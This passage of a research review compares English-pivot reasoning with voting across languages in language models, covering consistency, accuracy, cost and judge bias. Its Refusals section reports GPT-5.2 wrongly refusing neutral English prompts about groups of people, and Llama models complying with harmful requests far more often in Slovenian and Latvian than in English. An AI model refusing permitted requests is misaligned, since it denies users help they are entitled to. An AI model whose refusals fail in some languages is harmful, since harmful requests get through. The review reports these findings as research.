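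Even with the vote, about a quarter of the pairs disagreed, although every user's question was asked in the same set of languages. Translation errors are one cause. Another is random variation, which Piratla and colleagues found causes most differences between languages on factual questions. These models' default settings don't remove it. The instructions also differed between languages, because they were in the user's language at every stage, including the vote.

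### The missing comparison with an English pivot

The consistency results omit the English pivot and the most accurate method, which chose a language 13 times. The study therefore shows whether a pivot or a vote was more accurate, but not which gave more consistent answers.

Its other results allow a rough estimate of the pivot's consistency. On CLIKE, the pivot's accuracy was about halfway between the accuracy of reasoning in the user's language and in one chosen language. Expected consistency for those two methods was 56.8% and 66.4%, so accuracy alone would put the pivot at about 61%. To equal the vote's 74.1%, the pivot would need to gain about 13 points from something other than accuracy, twice as much as the vote did.

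Pivoting through English can easily give users of every language the same wrong answer. If the English version of the question about Stiglitz always leads to the University of Buenos Aires, every user gets that wrong university. A vote across languages can also give everyone the same wrong answer, but only if enough languages share it.

For Japanese and Arabic, the pivot narrowed the accuracy gap with English about as well as the vote did. Japanese accuracy was 27 points below English with direct answers, 0.7 points above it with the pivot, and 2.0 points below it with the vote. The Arabic gap fell from 23 points to about eight with either method. Chinese remained 12 points behind English with the pivot. Even equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same answers, because a model can get different questions right in each language.

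### Mandatory translation for software agents

The closest experiment on how a pivot language affects uniformity looked at models' actions rather than their answers. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave models the same tasks in 41 languages and recorded which tools they called, such as translation, search or a calculator, without running the tools. They compared the sequences of calls between languages and between two runs in the same language.

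Without randomness, the average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.84 between sequences from the same language and 0.61 between sequences from different languages. With some randomness, the averages were 0.70 and 0.60. Removing randomness made the models much more consistent within a language but hardly more consistent across languages, so randomness does not explain most of the differences between languages in how the models approached a task.

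The researchers then made translation into English the first step of every non-English task. They compared sequences of similar length, because short ones look more alike. The changes in similarity between languages were:

| Model | Non-English runs that already began with translation | Change when translation was mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | +0.06 to +0.07 |
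| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | 84% | −0.01 |

The pivot rule made three of the four models slightly more uniform. It changed little for Qwen, which already translated most tasks. Part of the gain comes from how uniformity is measured, though, because two runs that both have to start with translation will share at least their first step.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried voting over ten runs in the same language. This raised agreement across languages in both models they tested, but raised each model's agreement with itself more. They count this against voting because the gap between the two kinds of agreement widened. The rise across languages still helps users, since a Hindi speaker and a Tamil speaker would more often get the same steps. The study didn't test a vote over several languages, so it doesn't show which method gives more uniform answers either.

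In the same paper, the researchers told Gemma and Sarvam to reason in the language of the task, but the models did so in fewer than 1% of the runs checked, which were in languages with non-Latin scripts. A study that compares a pivot language with "reasoning in the user's language" may therefore be comparing two methods that both reason in English.

### Moral verdicts and launch decisions

Li and colleagues provide evidence on moral questions about the weaker kind of pivot, which leaves the question untranslated and has the model reason in English. They report how often a model's verdict on a dilemma changed when both the dilemma and the reasoning switched between English and Chinese, which is what users get without a pivot. They also report how often it changed when only the dilemma's language switched, which is close to what users would get with a pivot.

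| Model | Both languages switch | Only the dilemma's language switches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 13.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Ernie 4.5 21B | 36.5% | 28.0% |
| Average of all nine models | 21.0% | 18.3% |

Keeping the reasoning language fixed prevented only about one in eight of the changed verdicts, even though the reasoning language had about twice as much effect as the dilemma's language on how often models blamed the narrator overall. An overall rate can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions and cancel out, so a developer who looked only at that rate would overestimate how well the pivot had worked.

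The test may underestimate how well the pivot works. Some models, mainly Chinese ones, often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese dilemma. The study also ran each prompt only once, so some of the remaining changes could be due to chance. A full pivot, which also translates the dilemma, might work better, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

In another study, English reasoning had a much larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested how often a Sonnet model chose to launch, with prompts and reasoning in English or Japanese. If each run is independent, the launch rates also give the chance that an English speaker and a Japanese speaker would get the same decision:

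| Language of reasoning | Launch rate, English prompt | Launch rate, Japanese prompt | Chance of the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 93% | 7% | 13% |
| English for both | 93% | 80% | 76% |
| Japanese for both | 37% | 7% | 61% |

Reasoning in English made the decisions far more uniform because the model then launched in most cases for Japanese speakers too. The remaining difference in launch rates, 93% versus 80%, was not statistically significant. Decisions were slightly less uniform when the model reasoned in Japanese, but it launched far less often, which most people would also consider when choosing between the two options.

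A vote between one English chain and one Japanese chain would often end in a tie, so the designer's tie-breaking rule would decide the answer. The result also depends heavily on the prompt. The launch rate in English was 40% when the prompt didn't specify a reasoning language, so telling the model to reason in English more than doubled the rate even for English speakers.

### Political answers and the wording of translations

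Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, show why a pivot may not be enough even when its translations contain no mistakes. They had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic, a model wrote passages for each side and neutral ones, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

Within a single model, language and topic, differences in wording among ten requests accounted for 88% of the total variance, and removing randomness from the models didn't change this. Two accurate English translations of the same Thai question could be worded differently, and the model might then lean in different directions. A vote over several translations would average out some of this variation, even if all the translations were in English.

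Of the remaining variance, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so answers in one language could lean one way on immigration and the other way on gender. A developer couldn't fix this with one correction per language, though that might work for models' leniency in Chinese. All 11 models showed much the same pattern, so switching models would make little difference. Amayuelas and colleagues didn't test a pivot or a vote.

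Some models have little room to improve on simpler political questions. In Barmettler's test of yes-or-no questions on Swiss referendums, Claude gave the same vote in all four European languages 94% of the time without any special method, slightly less often than GPT-5.4. However, the scores leave out refusals. Mistral refused 42% of the questions in Romansh, so some Romansh speakers would have got no answer where German speakers got one.

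### Refusals

Harmful requests should be refused in every language, but translating prompts into English first (a pivot) can also spread mistaken refusals. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral prompts about different groups of people in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 of the prompts in English and none in Swahili. It refused nearly 18% of the English prompts about a "Black person". With a pivot, Swahili speakers would probably get these refusals too. A vote across English and several languages without the problem would override them.

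Models often refuse harmful requests most reliably in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) measured how often models complied with harmful requests in 12 European languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied 0.6% of the time in English, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. Accurately translating Latvian requests into English first could bring the Latvian rate close to the English one. The 70-billion-parameter version complied 3.3% of the time in English and 5.6% in Latvian, so translation could lower its Latvian rate by much less.

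The same study suggests that safety training in English doesn't always carry over to other languages. The researchers started with versions of both models that others had altered to stop refusing requests, and trained them to refuse again. After training in English only, the larger model complied with almost no harmful requests in English but with 19.8% in Slovenian. After training in all 12 languages, the Slovenian figure was 1.5%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training isn't enough, but their smaller model did slightly better with it, complying with 2.5% of harmful requests on average across the 12 languages, compared with 3.5% after training in all of them.

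A vote on refusals needs a rule for cases where the model refuses in some languages but not others. If a single refusal is enough to block an answer, harmful requests will rarely get through, but GPT-5.2's mistaken refusals in English will apply to everyone. Requiring a majority removes those mistakes but lets a harmful request through whenever most of the chosen languages are weakly protected. No published study seems to have tested whether either rule makes refusals more uniform across users' languages than an English pivot does.

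## What several languages cost and what the same budget buys in English

A vote over five languages takes five chains of reasoning, while pivoting to English takes one. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the vote is more accurate than other methods that use the same amount, such as a vote over five English answers. *x1* (2026) reports that a majority vote over ten languages was substantially more accurate than the same models' single answers, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one.

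Gains like this can disappear in a fair comparison. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared seven methods for improving small models' reasoning, many of which have a model judge its own work, against self-consistency at the same number of tokens. No method beat self-consistency in any of the four settings, and in six of the comparisons the method did significantly worse.

### The terms of the sum

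For a vote over several languages, the cost is

C = Σₗ (Tₗ + Rₗ) + A

Here Tₗ is the cost of translating the question into language l, Rₗ the cost of reasoning in that language, and A the cost of combining the answers. Tₗ is zero for the user's own language. A pivot to English has only the English terms. Both methods also have to translate the final answer back, which costs little if the answer is short.

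Translation adds relatively few tokens when a model reasons at length. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which Qwen3-4B does the reasoning and GPT-4.1 translates about a fifth of the questions. Averaged over all questions, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 tokens per question and Qwen wrote 6,623. Without translation, Qwen wrote 9,251, so translating the right questions may save computation.

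Combining the answers takes almost no compute if a program counts matching numbers, but it can take a lot if a judge model compares the answers in pairs. If the judge reads each pair in both orders so that position doesn't matter, it needs k(k − 1) comparisons for k answers, which is 12 for four answers and 272 for 17.

The chains usually cost the most, and their cost depends on the language. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, tends to produce more tokens for a language that its vocabulary covers poorly. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the Spanish text took 1.23 times as many tokens as the English, the Swahili 1.42 times, the Yoruba 3.14 times and the Amharic 6.76 times.

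The choice of tokenizer can matter as much as the language. Bengali took 1.69 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 5.32 times as many with Qwen2.5's. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a similar gap on a different text, with ratios of 1.56 and about 4.5. Câmara runs a company that develops competing language models, but the counts use public texts and tokenizers. The tokenizers date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may have different ratios.

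### One Swahili question, three methods

Suppose a user asks a question in Swahili that would take 100 tokens in English, and that an English chain of reasoning takes 400. In other languages, both numbers grow or shrink by Câmara's ratios. The vote uses English, Spanish, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali, and a program counts the answers. The model would have to write this many tokens:

| Method | With GPT-4o's tokenizer | With Qwen2.5's tokenizer |
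|---|---|---|
| English pivot (one translation, one chain) | 500 | 500 |
| Five English answers (one translation, five chains) | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Five languages (four translations, five chains) | 3,093 | 5,127 |

With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the five ratios add up to 6.47, so the chains take 2,588 tokens and the translations another 505. With Qwen's, they add up to 10.65, and Bengali accounts for half of that. One Bengali chain takes 2,128 tokens, more than five English chains take.

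The tokens used by the five-language vote would be enough for seven English chains with GPT-4o's tokenizer or twelve with Qwen's. Tests that match the number of answers rather than the number of tokens therefore tend to favor the multilingual vote.

If the chains run at the same time on separate processors, the user waits only for the slowest one. The pivot would take as long as writing 500 tokens, and so would the five English answers. The five languages would take as long as writing the Bengali translation and chain, which together come to 845 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 2,660 with Qwen's. Running the chains in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation, so the cost stays the same.

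Ratios from a legal text are only a rough guide to the length of reasoning. Sapenov and Savelka measured actual token use on their school questions. For Claude, Thai questions took 2.71 times as many tokens as English ones and replies took 2.01 times as many, which made the total cost 2.22 times as high. GPT-5.1's highest ratios were lower, at 1.84 for questions in Greek and 1.51 for replies in Icelandic.

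*EfficientXLang* (2025) found that models with strong multilingual abilities used significantly fewer tokens when reasoning in languages other than English and lost little accuracy, especially in high-resource languages. But *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that a language with shorter reasoning can cost more overall if it fails more often and the user has to try again. For example, a 300-token reasoning chain that works half the time takes an average of 600 tokens per success, while a 400-token chain that works 80% of the time takes 500.

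A designer could also spend the budget on one longer chain of reasoning. When Sapenov and Savelka raised Claude's reasoning effort from low to medium, it wrote about one and a half times as many tokens and its accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.2%. GPT-5.1 wrote more than six times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and its accuracy rose from 93.7% to 95.7%.

### Four languages against four English answers

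*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* gives the most detailed comparison with equal numbers of answers. In it, Gao and colleagues tested three models on GPQA and MGSM in 17 languages. The models, all now old, were Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The study has two English controls. In one, the model answers the same question several times with different random seeds. In the other, it answers several rewordings of the question. The second control matters because translating a question also rewords it, and rewording alone might change the answers.

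With 17 answers per question, the languages' oracle accuracy on GPQA was about eight points higher than that of either control. With four answers, averaged over random choices of languages, runs or rewordings, the results were:

| Model | Oracle: English repeated | Oracle: English reworded | Oracle: four languages | Vote: English repeated | Vote: English reworded | Vote: four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
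| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3% | 71.1% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |

For all three models, the four languages had the highest oracle accuracy but a lower vote accuracy than repeated English. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so any one of these vote gaps (1.0 to 2.9 points) could be chance, but all three favor English. These were human translations, so poor translation doesn't explain the gaps. Google's translations gave almost the same vote accuracy.

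On MGSM, the votes were closer. Voting across four random languages scored 91.7%, 92.0% and 92.6% for the three models, and voting over repeated English answers scored 92.5%, 92.0% and 94.0%. Qwen's single answers were right 84.7% of the time across the languages and 92.4% in English. Voting therefore corrected many mistakes in the other languages and almost none in English, but it only brought the languages close to the accuracy of one English answer, which takes a quarter as many samples.

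Mixing two English answers with two in other languages did slightly better than repeated answers in English for all three models. The largest lead was half a point, or about one question out of 250.

Voting across languages does better on some other tasks. In Diskind and colleagues' test of factual recall, it beat a vote over 13 English answers by about four points. Fu and Lu compared a vote across languages with a vote over repeated verdicts in one language. The vote across languages lost by 10 points on XCOPA and 17 on Wino-X, but won by about one or two points on the other four tests. Another language may help most when it lets the model recall a fact that it can't recall in English. A maths problem already includes the facts needed to solve it, so other languages mainly add variety there.

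### Why adding languages can lower the vote

Gao and colleagues found that Qwen's vote accuracy on GPQA fell as they added languages, while its oracle accuracy kept rising. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly in English, French and Japanese, but chooses the same wrong option in Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili. A vote among the first three languages is right, but a vote among all seven is wrong by four to three. Oracle accuracy counts the question as solved in both cases, because at least one language gives the correct answer.

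This happens because languages added later are often weaker, and because the correct answer to a hard question may appear in only a few languages. Part of the fall may also come from the researchers reporting only the best result for each number of languages. There are 2,380 ways to choose four languages out of 17 but only one way to choose all 17, so smaller sets have more chances to score well by luck.

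Oracle accuracy depended less on the choice of languages than voting accuracy did. With four languages, Qwen's oracle accuracy ranged from 65.6% to 74.3%, and even the worst set came within half a point of repeated English. To get good accuracy from voting, a designer first has to find a good set of languages.

### What oracle accuracy rewards

The system has to give the user a single answer. If Qwen answered a GPQA question in four random languages and the system picked one of the answers at random, it would be right 41.5% of the time. A majority vote raises this to 51.7%, still far below the oracle figure of 70.0%.

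Guessing also inflates oracle accuracy. GPQA questions have four options, so four blind guesses have a 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, chance of including the right answer. That is higher than Qwen's oracle accuracy with repeated English and almost as high as its oracle accuracy with four languages. Seventeen blind guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time, while the models reached about 90% with 17 languages.

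A model can thus raise its oracle accuracy just by making more varied mistakes. This is less of a problem on MGSM, where the answers are numbers and lucky guesses are rare. Using four languages still gave higher oracle accuracy on MGSM than repeated English, but only by about two points (95.8% against 93.7% for Qwen). These extra correct answers are less likely to be lucky guesses, though voting mostly failed to select them.

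### Judges that prefer certain languages

Gao and colleagues also tried having each model judge its own answers instead of taking a vote. The model compared the answers in pairs, and the one that won the most comparisons became the final answer. Judging took more computation than voting but was less accurate on GPQA in all 12 combinations of model and type of answer. The largest drop was for Llama with four human-translated languages, from 50.2% with voting to 39.3% with judging.

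The judges often seemed to choose an answer for its language rather than its content. In one set of four languages, Qwen picked the German answer 36.2% of the time when it was right and 36.5% when it was wrong. It picked the Arabic answer 6.1% of the time when it was right and 8.1% when it was wrong. An incorrect German answer was about six times as likely to be picked as a correct Arabic one. These rates come from different questions, some harder than others, but a judge that recognised good reasoning should have picked correct Arabic answers far more often.

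R1-Distill-Llama was better at this. It picked Russian answers 26.5% of the time when they were right and 13.7% when they were wrong, and it preferred correct answers in every language tested. It was also the only model that got better results from judging answers in several languages than from judging English ones. Newer reasoning models may be even better judges, but this study isn't enough to tell.

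### Letting the model choose its language

Having the model choose one suitable language before it starts reasoning would use less compute than combining answers from several. Gao and colleagues told the models to do this for each GPQA question. When the prompt didn't limit the options, all three chose English at least 99.7% of the time, so this was effectively ordinary English reasoning with a longer prompt.

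Leaving English off a list of permitted languages didn't always stop models from reasoning in it. R1-Distill-Llama still used English at least 99.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 mostly avoided English when it was also instructed to translate the question, but then it used only one other language 83.4% of the time.

A study could easily credit languages with a gain they didn't cause. R1-Distill-Llama reached its best vote accuracy, 66.3%, with a prompt that permitted only languages other than English. This was more than three points above repeated English, but the model didn't follow that instruction, so the improvement must have come from the prompt's wording or from chance.

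### Fewer languages and shorter chains

Some researchers accept that a vote needs several languages and try to make it cheaper. In UL-XCoT, which they presented at the ACL conference in 2026, Zhang and colleagues drop some languages before the reasoning starts and stop unpromising chains early. The system uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. It works as follows:

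1. Before answering any questions, the model reads the same set of texts in every language. The system averages the hidden states for each language and finds the directions in which the averages differ most.
2. The system reduces the part of each hidden state that lies in those directions, so that what remains depends more on meaning and less on language.
3. For each new question, it compares the hidden states for the different translations with those for the user's version, and keeps the 9 to 12 most similar languages.
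4. The model starts a chain in each of these languages. After a short warm-up, the system tracks how the hidden states change from layer to layer and stops between 20% and 60% of the chains, tending to keep those that behave like the others.
5. The remaining chains vote.

The second step replaces a hidden state h with (I − λBBᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of B are the language directions. Setting λ = 1 would remove the language directions entirely. Zhang and colleagues use 0.4, so the result is only partly neutral between languages.

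They tested the system with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On the easiest level of PolyMath, removing parts of the system had these effects:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.8% | 3,092 | 24.6 s |
| Without early stopping | 81.4% | 3,893 | 30.7 s |
| Without language selection | 84.4% | 5,560 | 36.2 s |
| Without any of its components | 85.2% | 7,518 | 35.9 s |

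The full system used 59% fewer tokens than the version without any of its components, but it cut waiting time by only 31% and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. Waiting time falls less because the chains run in parallel, so stopping one saves the user time only if it would have finished last. Tokens also fell by a larger share than waiting time on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice exam in 29 languages. Compared with the equal-weight vote of Qin and colleagues, the system cut tokens from 27,679 to 10,544 and waiting time from 134 to 94 seconds, while raising accuracy from 40.5% to 43.6%.

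To check that the languages were contributing something, Zhang and colleagues applied the same early stopping to several chains in the user's own language. UL-XCoT had the higher average at every level of difficulty, and they conclude that using several languages helps. That is clearly true for a Swahili speaker, whose accuracy on the easiest level rose from 9.6% to 83.2%. But their results for English questions, where all the chains were in English, tell a different story:

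| PolyMath level | UL-XCoT, average of 18 languages | UL-XCoT, best of 18 languages | English chains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 83.8% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Medium | 31.1% | 38.4% | 45.6% |
| High | 13.6% | 17.6% | 29.6% |
| Top | 10.6% | 13.6% | 22.4% |

English chains alone beat UL-XCoT in all 18 languages at all four levels, and by wide margins on the harder problems. This strengthens the case for a pivot with several English chains, but the study doesn't test one, so it doesn't show how much of the English advantage would remain after translation.

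UL-XCoT also saves less in practice than its token counts suggest, because it needs the question in every language before it can discard any language, so it doesn't reduce the number of translations. Keeping the chains that behave most like the others could eliminate the only correct one. The method also needs a model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide.

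Training can also reduce the number of chains needed. After Elhady and colleagues trained models to agree across languages, a vote over eight answers reached more than 95% of the accuracy of a vote over 32. The smaller vote uses a quarter of the computation, not counting the training.

### One chain in a well-chosen language

*AdaMCoT*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, trains a model to choose for each question between answering directly and reasoning first in another language. Each question therefore needs only one chain and no vote.

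To create the training examples, the model answers prompts directly and through English, Chinese and Indonesian. GPT-4o turns the answers reached through another language into final replies in the user's language, then scores every reply from 0 to 10 for accuracy, made-up content, repetition and how well it follows instructions. The researchers keep the best reply to each prompt if it scores at least 9, and train the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the reply. This moves much of the computation from answering questions to training, which drew on about two million English and Chinese prompts.

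In one example, a user asks in Indonesian for Singapore's longest expressway. The original Llama 3.1 8B names the wrong road, while the trained version reasons in English and answers correctly. On a test of common misconceptions in 32 languages, training improved Llama's score in 31, including a rise from 36.1% to 49.7% in Bengali. On the same test with Qwen2.5 7B, AutoCAP, which generates several reasoning chains and takes a weighted vote, scored below the model's direct answers in 30 of the 32 languages. The developers of a rival method ran this reproduction of AutoCAP, so it might score higher if others ran it.

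Consistency improved more than accuracy. On a set of exam questions in English, Chinese and Indonesian, Qwen's consistency rose from 73.3% to 91.3%, while its accuracy rose by less than three points in each language. On logic questions, its consistency rose from 59.1% to 85.8%. A designer who wants consistent answers may therefore get much of the benefit without generating several chains per question.

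For open-ended requests, the researchers compared the trained router with versions that always used the same route. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10:

| Llama 3.1 8B | English | Chinese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.33 | 7.53 | 7.51 |
| Always reasons in English | 8.35 | 7.71 | 7.86 |
| Always reasons in Chinese | 6.99 | 7.38 | 7.23 |
| Chooses a route for each request | 8.35 | 8.13 | 8.13 |

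Choosing a route beat always reasoning in English by 0.42 points in Chinese and 0.27 in Indonesian, and made no difference in English. GPT-4o also selected the training examples, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly. On the misconceptions test, the router chose English most often and a direct answer second most often, so for many questions it worked much like an English pivot. It could still write a Chinese poem directly in Chinese, where going through English would not have helped and might have made the poem worse.

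## Whether the major languages decide the outcome

When a model reasons only in English, that one language determines the answer. Voting across several languages is meant to spread that influence, but including a language in the vote doesn't guarantee that it affects the result. If the combined answer almost always matches the model's answer in English or a few other high-resource languages, those languages decide the outcome, and reasoning in the others changes very little.

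### Counting languages or counting groups

Suppose a model gives answer A in English, German, French, Spanish and Russian, and answer B in Swahili and Japanese. If each language counts once, A wins by five to two. If the five European languages count as one group, B wins by two to one. The right count depends on whether five matching European answers are five pieces of evidence or one piece repeated. If the five languages always agree, their answer wins every vote, whatever the Swahili and Japanese answers are.

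Researchers often take a vote among answers in whichever languages a test happens to include. Yu and colleagues used the eleven languages of MGSM: Chinese, English, Bengali, German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Russian, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Arabic and Hindi are not included. Five of the eleven are European, and with Bengali, six belong to the Indo-European family, which is enough for a majority.

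Language families only roughly predict which languages' answers will agree, though. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested nine models' spatial reasoning in eight languages and grouped the languages by the models' scores. It grouped English with German and Spanish, Chinese with Japanese and Korean, and Arabic with Thai, which is unrelated to Arabic and uses a different script.

Some models also give similar answers in related languages, while others do not. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from the database Wikidata and made false versions by swapping in the wrong subject or object. Five models then judged the statements true or false in six European languages, Korean and Japanese. On the false statements, the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo fell into two groups, one for the European languages and one for Korean and Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash's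 answers did not split this way, but it had an advantage because it had also written the test sentences.

In this case, European dominance would make a vote more accurate. When the false statements had a plausible wrong subject, Llama rejected 76% of them in English and between 56% and 70% in the other European languages, but fewer than 30% in Korean or Japanese. It accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean, more than in English, so it seems to have tended to answer "true" in Korean. Linguists usually put Korean and Japanese in separate families, so a vote by language family would give them two votes and the European languages one. That vote would often accept these false statements by two to one.

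### How many independent votes there are

Instead of choosing between five votes and one, a designer can estimate how many independent votes a set of languages is worth. The usual formula is

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of votes and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0, a mistake in one language is no more likely when there is a mistake in another. If r is 1, the languages are always right or wrong together.

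*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the probability that it is right. A single vote then has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the votes are correlated, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), and the variance of the average becomes

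p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have this variance. For 13 languages and r = 0.5, it is 13 / (1 + 12 × 0.5) = 1.86, so 13 languages count as fewer than two. The number can never exceed 1/r, which is why adding languages soon stops helping:

| Correlation between votes | 5 languages | 13 languages | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
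| 0 | 5.0 | 13.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

This version assumes that every pair of languages is equally correlated. If the correlations differ, the effective number for an equal-weight vote is n² divided by the sum of all the correlations, including each language's correlation of 1 with itself. In the seven-language example, if the European languages have a correlation of 0.6 with one another and every other pair has a correlation of zero, the effective number is 49 / (7 + 20 × 0.6), or 2.6. Giving the European group, Swahili and Japanese a third of the weight each raises it to 3.4.

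Different models can make such similar errors that most of their votes are redundant. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one English sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the majority. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

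Kohli also kept only the best model from each developer, which is like keeping one vote per language family. This lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Chains of thought also raised the correlation, to 0.456. These figures are for different models working in English. One model answering in several languages uses the same parameters and training data throughout, so its votes could easily be more correlated.

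### Weights that favor strong languages

Weighting votes by accuracy can restore the dominance that grouping removed. Suppose that in the seven-language example the European group is right 90% of the time, Japanese 70% and Swahili 50%. Log-odds weighting gives them weights of 2.2, 0.8 and 0, so A wins again. This is reasonable if the accuracies were measured on similar questions.

Weighting votes by accuracy may also favor those that add the least new information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models than among weaker ones. If the same is true of languages, giving more weight to English, German and French favors languages in which a model tends to make the same mistakes. In Kohli's test, weighting the models by accuracy raised the majority vote's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

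When there is no answer key, languages can be weighted by the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) combines a model's answers across languages, giving more weight to those in which the model is more confident. On a multilingual exam, Qwen2.5-14B's answers were much more spread out when it was wrong (an average entropy of 0.98) than when it was right (0.41). In theory, the best combination would score 77.0%, higher than the model's score in any single language. The model may be most confident in a language other than English. If a fact comes from a Hindi article, the noise account of Piratla and colleagues implies that the model will usually be most confident in Hindi. But for facts that are common everywhere, the model is probably more confident in high-resource languages.

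*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) used a similar signal for training. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about everyday culture several times in English and several times in the local language. The language with the more consistent answers supplied the target answer for the other. This training raised the model's average score on English questions about 16 countries and regions from 53.6% to 58.9%.

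Speakers of other languages gained much less on average. Scores on questions in the local languages rose only from 45.7% to 45.9%, but results varied widely by language. Spanish rose from 62.9% to 72.3% for questions about Spain, while Hausa fell from 24.6% to 21.3% and Amharic from 4.2% to 1.7%. The researchers attribute the losses in low-resource languages to a shortage of training examples. So knowledge transferred from the local-language questions to their English versions, but the weakest languages benefited little. Elhady and colleagues also tested using English as the only training target, which would rule out even the transfer into English.

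### Which language a model believes

A model that combines answers can favor some languages over others, but it doesn't always favor English. The judges that Gao and colleagues tested tended to pick answers in high-resource languages, but *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found evaluators that rated text in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic above text in English and French.

Documents that contradict each other provide a cleaner test. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) used news articles in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They inserted contradictory invented facts into two of the articles. For example, one article named John Delcroft as the original singer of a made-up band, and the other named John Ashwren. They asked a model who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again. If the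 model named the singer from the Chinese article both times, the language had determined its answer. Each of the 12 models answered 4,500 questions.

The models favored every other language over Russian, whether the articles came to 1,000 words in total or 25,000. They could find facts in Russian articles when there was nothing else to choose from, so poor comprehension doesn't explain this. In the short texts, they favored English over German, Turkish and Russian, but favored English and Chinese about equally. In the longest texts, they favored Chinese over all the others, although the preference was less certain against English and Turkish. Chinese-made models showed much the same pattern as Western ones, with a slight additional bias against English.

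The paper says that language decided less than 10% of cases, but this seems to be a miscalculation. It divides the count for one pair of languages by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs, instead of by the 120 for each pair. For GPT-5 mini, English won 93 of the 120 comparisons with Russian and lost four, so language decided 81% of them. That was the highest share for any model and language pair in the longest texts, though a few shares in shorter texts were somewhat higher. Other factors, probably including the names themselves, decided the remaining comparisons.

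Several models also favored the language of the question. GPT-5 nano hardly ever gave the answer from a Russian article unless the question was in Russian. So when a model reads all the answers under instructions in the user's language, as in the vote used by Diskind and colleagues, it could favor the answer in that language.

English has a clearer advantage when models match captions to images. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) used 953 pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as whether a man is feeding an elephant or a giraffe. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into 13 languages. Twelve models then had to choose between a correct caption for an image in one language and an incorrect one in another.

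On average, the models wrongly chose English over another language more often than they made the opposite mistake. The difference, per example, was 0.24 for Azerbaijani, 0.15 for Slovak, 0.09 for German, and 0.05 for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese. Closeness to English can't alone explain these differences, since German's was larger than Arabic's. The preference for English appeared mainly when the captions were hard to tell apart. It was strong for a picture whose captions differed in saying "small" or "tiny", while the models made few mistakes when the researchers paired captions at random.

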